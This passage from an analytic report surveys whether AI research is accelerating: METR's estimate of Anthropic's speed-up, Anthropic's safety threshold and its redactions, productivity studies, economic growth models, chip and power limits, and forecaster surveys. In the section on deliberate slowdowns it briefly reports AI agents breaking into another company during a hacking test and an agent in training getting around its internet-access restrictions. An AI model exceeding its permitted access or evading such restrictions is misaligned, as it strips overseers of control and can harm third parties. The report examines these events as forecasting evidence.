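Other possible causes of the acceleration are a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks that non-AI causes played a large role in late 2025, when it began. But according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they could not explain why it had lasted so long. The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's contribution had grown over time. METR guessed that by October AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80%.

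The 80% refers to the increase in pace, so without AI the company would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the pace without it would have been about 1.45 times the old rate. Nobody can tell from the published evidence which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate.

Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of capability by checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four had accelerated, and Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method. Reasoning models don't explain much of METR's result, because they were in use well before October 2025 and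 had already raised the earlier rate. But another new method with a similarly large effect would look much like help from AI in a chart of test scores.

Besides catching up, Todd suggested that the early-2026 jump could have come from an unusually large training run, because Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models and was probably about five times larger. A company can't repeat an increase that large every few months. His third possible explanation was that models were learning general skills for working independently, which would make scores on tests of AI agents rise faster and faster. The fourth was that AI had already made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to start a feedback loop, though he did not think that was happening. The internal data have since made the large training run a poor explanation and the feedback loop a better one. They don't rule out the third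 explanation, since general skills could make scores on agent tests rise faster even if research had not sped up as much.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Staff said they mostly used AI as an assistant, though they described "signs of life" that suggested it could soon do more alone. If AI caused most of the acceleration, this is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, but not yet in Good's.

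METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the following 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic improvement, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. The finding gives some reason to doubt that progress will suddenly halt in 2027. It is much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating, because a company could continue improving its models at twice the old rate without speeding up further.

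### What readers have to take on trust

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

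That is a reasonable defence, but it means the people with the strongest evidence either work for Anthropic or have agreed not to publish it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the offering as potentially the largest ever. Investors would probably like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

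Anthropic had a reason to play the figure down as well. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and the company has promised to have stronger protections in place by the time it gets there. They include making its models harder to steal and monitoring its own AI development closely. As Cotra explains, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

- Overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic expects it to be.
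- This is plausibly because AI is automating the research, and not because computing power or other inputs are growing faster.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

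METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main study, concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to KSL, METR also said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's estimates have moved towards METR's since then. Zvi notes that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. In early November, the company wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Whether she is right depends partly on how fast Anthropic progressed between March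 2024 and October 2025. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, so if progress in that period was unusually slow, 1.9 times that rate might fall well short of the threshold.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic publicly before, which makes its judgement easier to trust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said Anthropic's evidence did not support it. The case relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is close to what METR reported six months later.

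But METR depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose that access in future if it criticises redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Why twelve times the output is not twelve times the pace

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

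| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | How much more people think they get done with AI than without it |
| Merged code, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code added to the company's software per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Speed at which test scores rise, from all causes |
| AECI, with 80% of the increase due to AI | About 1.7 times | The same, from AI alone |

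The first two rows concern uplift and the last two concern acceleration. Even if the polls are accurate, a twelvefold uplift would not produce a twelvefold acceleration. Research requires computing power as well as researchers' time. If labour accounts for a third of what goes into research, making people 12 times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of about 2.3, the cube root of 12. Better models also come from both better software and growth in training compute. If each used to provide half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace becomes (2.3 + 1)/2, or about 1.65 times the old one.

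This is close to METR's figure for AI alone, but the match means little. With the same assumptions, an uplift of 5 gives a pace of about 1.35 and an uplift of 20 gives about 1.85, both well within METR's uncertainty. If labour accounted for half of research instead of a third, an uplift of 12 would give 2.2. So the polls are compatible with a doubling of pace, as METR says, but they would also have been compatible with a fairly wide range of other results.

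People also do different work once AI makes some of it easy. A researcher might ask for ten charts where she would once have made one. She could correctly report that making them by hand would have taken ten times as long, but the other nine may have added very little to the research.

Counting code avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but using the count to estimate a researcher's total output requires assumptions. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much total output rises when a researcher merges eight times as much code. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, he found that every standard economic model he tried gave a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

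In a simple version of the argument, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and she can partly replace other work with code, for example by running a quick test instead of thinking a question through. In the standard model for this case, her output rises by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. If coding took only a third of her time, her output would rise by the cube root, so eight times as much code would double her research.

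If she can't replace any other work with code, each project needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding took no time, she could at most double her number of projects, because the other half of the work would fill her week, so she would have no use for more than twice as much code. A remark accompanying Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong makes this point. The eightfold increase therefore means either that researchers have changed how they work or that many of the new lines are less useful than the old ones. Programmers have long known that more code isn't always better, and AI can write long programs where a careful person would write short ones, so the argument depends mostly on the assumption about quality.

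### Trials with programmers

The best way to measure uplift is to have people do similar tasks with and without AI, choosing at random which tasks get it. METR did this in early 2025. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes it, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each small enough to finish in an hour or two. They estimated how long every task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to one condition, and the programmers recorded their screens while they worked.

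In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% more productive. They worked on mature projects they knew well, where an assistant helps less, and they used tools that are now far out of date. The trial is therefore a poor guide to the productivity gain from current models, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

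This alone is not reason enough to dismiss the Slack polls, though. The programmers were wrong by a factor of about one and a half, and correcting for an error of that size would reduce Anthropic's 12 to about 8, still a very large uplift. The error could well be larger now, since people who have used AI for everything for a year are losing their sense of how long the work would take without it.

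A later trial did not settle the question because the programmers who liked AI most were reluctant to take part. METR (2026) said in February that it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI, mainly because programmers now expected to gain more from it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, made the problem worse. Some participants also said that when they could use AI agents, they favored tasks the agents did well.

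For example, suppose that AI makes half of all programmers three times as fast and the other half only 10% faster. If everyone in the first group stays out of a trial because they refuse to work without AI, even a perfectly run trial will find an uplift of only 1.1. METR expects this problem to grow as AI improves, so the most reliable method of measuring uplift stops working when the uplift becomes large. A company could avoid the problem by requiring a random selection of its staff to work without AI for a few weeks. That would be expensive if the uplift is even half as large as the polls indicate, but it would provide better evidence than any poll.

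### What the companies count for themselves

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the history of the company's work into stages. At first, people wrote all the code. Then they copied short pieces from chatbots, and later they let agents edit whole files. Now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The essay gives no date for the final stage, in which Claude builds and trains its successor.

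In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect all the estimates.

A straight line through these two figures reaches half of the work in about February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. Todd's extrapolation, which Zvi quotes, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Either projection would support the forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher soon. However, Claude presumably took over the easiest work first, and the last quarter of the tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. The index also doesn't directly measure how important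 the work is, so Claude could lead a quarter of it without making any of the major contributions that METR looked for and did not find.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. If that analysis shows how the index scores of the unreleased models were calculated, outsiders could at least check the steeper line, even if the causes remain secret.

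In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards one. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That may be normal for an intern, but it means the number of agents a company can use well is limited by how many people can watch them.

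Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat, even as its models' scores on public benchmarks kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with a general acceleration of AI research. It can still be consistent with METR's result, which concerns a different company and measures how fast test scores rise rather than how well models do real research. METR warns that the AECI's focus on checkable tasks could exaggerate the acceleration, though it adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

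Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

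Two papers are a very small sample. The judges had spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own answers, and Anthropic has since trained at least three stronger models. Still, the agents failed at what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which it expects to drive the fastest part of the takeoff, but succeeded at the work that used to fill most of a researcher's week. Without people to choose the questions and throw out the bad answers, such agents would produce many papers that nobody should accept. A team that does both could work much faster with them, which is roughly how Anthropic's staff described their work to METR.

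## Limits from chips, power and the wider economy

METR's study covered research inside one company, most of it done on computers. Whether faster AI research would transform the rest of the world as quickly depends on how much of the world's work AI can speed up and on how fast people can build the chips, power stations and machines AI needs.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours' worth of the work a hundred times faster. That part now takes less than an hour, but the rest still takes ten, so the whole job goes about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take ten hours, so the speedup can't exceed 10 times.

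Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They call production a "weak link" process when its tasks can't easily replace one another. As some industries become very productive, their goods get cheap and most spending moves to the industries that improve slowly. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. Farming is the usual example, and computing may be another. Aghion and colleagues note that machines calculate about a hundred billion times faster than in the 1940s, yet economic growth has not sped up.

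They also consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If the economy still needs physical work, and that work doesn't improve much, output won't explode even though intelligence does. Output will explode if the AI can also make physical work improve ever faster, but natural laws may prevent this in some cases. For example, thermodynamics limits how efficient a power station can be, however intelligent its designer is.

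Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the weak links. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of the work that now makes up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They put the cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of that would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and more than threefold if it is 0.75.

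These figures are low partly because the assumption that "nothing else changes" leaves the replaced workers idle. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a similar model but lets workers and other resources move to the tasks that AI can't do. The table shows the factor by which output rises in each case if all tasks start out equal and AI does unlimited amounts of 90% of them.

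| σ | Freed resources stay idle | Freed resources move to the remaining tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Moving the resources makes a tenfold difference in every row. The real figure is probably somewhere between the columns, since accountants can't become electricians overnight but many could retrain within a decade. If output rose 27-fold in 12 years, growth would average more than 30% a year, so even strong weak-link effects don't rule out very fast economic growth once AI can do 90% of the work.

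The right value of σ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in America, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. But when machines get cheaper, firms also give them more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. That supports a lower figure for substitution between tasks, though nobody has data from an economy where cognitive work is nearly free. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to their different views of weak links.

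### When the same models explode

Aghion and colleagues show that models of this kind can also produce a singularity:

- If AI does every task in making goods and technology keeps improving, growth speeds up without limit, though output stays finite at every date.
- If AI does every task in research, and past discoveries make new ones easier to find, output becomes infinite at a finite date.
- If σ is 1, partial automation can be enough. In one of their examples, AI does only half the tasks in production and half in research.

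Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find counts against the case for a takeoff driven by research. AI might help by absorbing far more existing knowledge than any person can, but this wouldn't help if the easy discoveries have run out.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business, where their productivity at a given task has risen 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

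In their intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes only if a measure of the total feedback exceeds 1. They put this measure at 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. A small error in the inputs could be enough to lift the 0.95 above 1, although, as with r, an explosion just above the threshold would be slow.

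The inputs could easily contain such an error. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even their fast case is too slow, and expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, bringing growth of at least 30% by 2040. An AI that learned to do most jobs within a few years would also break with the history of the computer industry. The simulations therefore give good reason to expect a delay between capable AI and fast growth, but they can't show when capable AI will arrive.

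Such AI could still be dangerous even if growth were slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the same weak links that delay the benefits may bring the dangers closer, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP but could still help someone attack the financial system.

### Labour that can be copied

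*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At that rate, about ten times the average since 1900, the economy would double every two to three years. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance by 2100 if someone builds sufficiently advanced AI.

Their own case extends to workers of every kind the idea that AI could turn money directly into researchers. The return to research across the American economy is only about a third, so research alone could not sustain an explosion. But if output can buy workers as well as machines, doubling all these inputs should roughly double output even without new ideas. Better ideas add to that gain, so growth accelerates. On their figures, growth would still accelerate if doubling the inputs raised output by only about 60%.

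Another version of the argument doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, and that the brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 prices, the computing for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. Growth would pass 30% a year if the economy invested a fifth of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Falling chip prices would close a tenfold gap in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

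The supply of chips also limits how many of these AI workers could run. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million of them. If that number grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI computing power, it would pass the human workforce of about 3.5 billion in three years.

They review nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Together the objections still leave them at roughly even odds of it this century, given AI that can do nearly all human work. These are the ones they take most seriously:

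- Governments might restrict the training or use of AI.
- Land, energy or machinery might not expand fast enough. China, the best recent example of rapid growth, managed about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its peak.
- Some tasks, especially physical ones, might take decades longer to automate than others.
- AI might be too unreliable or disobedient for firms to use without people checking it.

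The rate of economic growth depends heavily on how fast automation happens. If AI makes output 10,000 times larger, growth would average 12% a year over 80 years, or 30% a year over 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most. That may be right, but someone could accept their whole argument and still expect no explosive growth before 2030.

### Robots that build robots

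Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots did the work and all output were reinvested. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

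The robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. On weak links, Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. He accepts that haircuts and childcare would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but his estimate concerns physical output, not GDP. He and Jones could therefore both be right if factories multiply while measured GDP growth stays modest.

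The economy he models doesn't double every year at first, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In his simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. The tables also describe established industries, whereas new factories often take longer than planned to run properly.

So even on Binder's estimate, a takeoff that lasted a year would happen in a physical world much like today's. The AI could invent new weapons or medicines in that time, or take control of existing machines, but most of its own factories would take longer to build.

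### Chips, memory and power

Companies are already building as fast as they can. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their planned spending. Fortune reported in August that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion.

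Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Three more years at 77% would take it to about $4 trillion in 2029, roughly an eighth of America's present GDP. Unless AI has started to grow the economy by then, the supply of chips will have to grow more slowly, and AI progress will probably slow with it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. The likely slowdown is a good reason to give the next few years a higher chance of a takeoff than the years just after them. It is also a reason to move forecasts considerably later if there has been no takeoff by about 2030.

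Memory was already in short supply before this year's spending. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had customers for all the memory it would make in 2026. That December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply more to data centres.

New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. An AI that designed a much better factory in 2027 might therefore get few chips from it before 2030, unless it also found a way to build the factory much faster.

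Getting power also takes time, though companies can avoid some of the delay. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. It uses about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. But a company can put gas turbines next to its data centre instead of waiting for the grid, and xAI said it built the first Colossus in 122 days.

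These delays limit a long takeoff much more than a short one. If the takeoff lasts a year, it will use chips that companies have already installed or ordered, and no factory started during that year will matter. Whether those chips are enough depends mostly on how much computing power AI research needs for its experiments.

### Invention, adoption and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, their adoption, and their diffusion through society. A breakthrough in methods can take months, while diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Owners first swapped a steam engine for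 one large motor, and the big gains came only after they rearranged the factory around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also doubt that AI can improve far in isolation, because a lot of useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the world. Self-driving cars, for example, had to gain experience gradually, since nobody could safely release an early version on every road.

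Firms have adopted AI slowly so far. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). METR's time horizon roughly quadrupled over a period of the same length. If adoption keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half of all firms in early 2031, but it could do so in late 2029 if it follows an S-curve that is still steepening.

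This measure counts a firm as a user whether it has one chatbot subscription or has handed most of its work to agents, so it misses any rise in how much each firm uses AI. Existing users are evidently buying much more. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion by August 2026, according to Sherwood News and The Business Times.

Using more AI doesn't always raise output by much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases roughly fits the weak-link argument. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest of the job, a 30% gain in releases would mean that coding had been about 36%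 of the work. Even instant coding could then raise releases by only 56%. The download figures suggest that demand for new software is a further limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore fits the economy of 2026 well, but it is a weaker argument against a takeoff inside AI companies. Those companies use their own models as soon as they work, don't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator, and can rearrange research around AI in weeks. Only the claim about learning from the real world applies to them, and it is stronger for robotics and medicine than for training methods, which a company can test on its own computers.

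Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before ordinary AI has finished spreading. His median estimate is that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge jobs ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them, but that AI will outdo the greatest human experts in most fields only four years after that same starting point. He based the ten years on the personal computer, which took about twenty, and shortened the estimate because AI has so far spread faster.

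AI could also help install itself. A firm that bought computers in 1985 had to hire people to set them up and train the staff, but a capable AI could do most of that work. No earlier technology could do this, so history is a poor guide to how much time it would save. Alexander thinks regulation is the main reason the gap might still be long.

### Deliberate slowdown

People could also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most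 capable models, with no fixed end date. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A two-week pause has little effect on a forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling. The actual delay may be shorter, because chips keep arriving and researchers can plan the next run during the pause. A company that cancels a public release can still use the model for its own research. A ban on tool use could have a larger effect, because AI agents need tools to run experiments, and a lasting ban would interrupt the feedback loop.

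Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed longer-lasting measures: independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace in October, the month after the essay.

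The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown in its dates, so readers have to allow for one themselves. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 on that assumption, spread evenly over the year, then halving the pace of progress from 1 January would push everything due after June into 2028 and reduce the 60% to 30%. If the forecaster sees a one-in-four chance of such a slowdown, the overall figure is about 53%, so a slowdown has to be both likely and large to change the forecast much.

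Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold back explosive growth for decades. They point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out. As AI gets cheaper to train, a ban would need ever more surveillance. For now, though, training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide, so restrictions would be easiest to enforce in the years that the earliest forecasts cover. A three-year delay would make every prediction of a takeoff in 2027 wrong, though it would hardly affect Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast for the century.

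Rivalry makes such a delay less likely. By one measure, Chinese models are about four months behind American ones, so if only American companies stopped, they could lose their lead within months. President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI. The voluntary accord he signed that month with six technology companies covers internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, but neither has promised to limit training.

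## Surveys, forecasting panels and experts who changed their minds

Predicting when a takeoff will happen requires weighing algorithms, chips, the economy and the chance of a slowdown together. Pooling many people's forecasts can average out individual mistakes. The large surveys put human-level AI in the 2040s or later, but in November 2026 several prominent people said superintelligence could well arrive within one to three years.

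### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered its largest survey, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they think the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

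AI Impacts asked a separate group when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their 50% year was 2116. This conflicts with the first group's earlier date for machines that could do every task better than people, because jobs consist of tasks and such machines could also do every job. Nobody had to reconcile the two dates, since different people answered each question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling both groups and giving a range instead of a median, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

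AI Impacts ran the newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so nearly all of the change came after the release of ChatGPT.

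AI Impacts has also asked directly about an intelligence explosion, presenting the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, 54% of respondents gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, and about the same share did in 2023.

The 2022 survey also asked how soon machines would be vastly better than people at every profession once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. The low two-year figure is only weak evidence against a vertical takeoff, because the two years start when machines can do every task, including plumbing, and that would probably come after an explosion in software.

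### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It started in 2025 with about 340 experts and 60 superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

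Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, which puts their overall median later than 2050.

The panel also forecasts what most panellists will *agree* has happened, which isn't quite the same as forecasting the event. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. One person might answer 23% because she gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects everyone to recognise it. Another might be sure that progress will be slower but expect about a quarter of the panel to misjudge it. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the figure as a plain probability. It corrected the wording after criticism in which titotal played a large part, according to a reader's comment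 on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, are much earlier. On 26 July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a harder Turing test and also assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it even if AI had already taken over AI research. Both forecasts predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic.

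A small October 2026 poll shows how much a looser definition can change the answer. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median answer is therefore three to five years, even though 52% also said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could shift any of these figures by up to ten points.

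| Survey | When | Who answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, split between the two questions | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| | | | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers, split in the same way | Every task | 2042 |
| | | | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts | Panel agrees that AI beats most professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
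| | | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| | | About 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks | In three to five years |

### How accurate these groups have been

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but the same groups have made predictions that have come due. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

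| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026, if the Navier–Stokes proof holds |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
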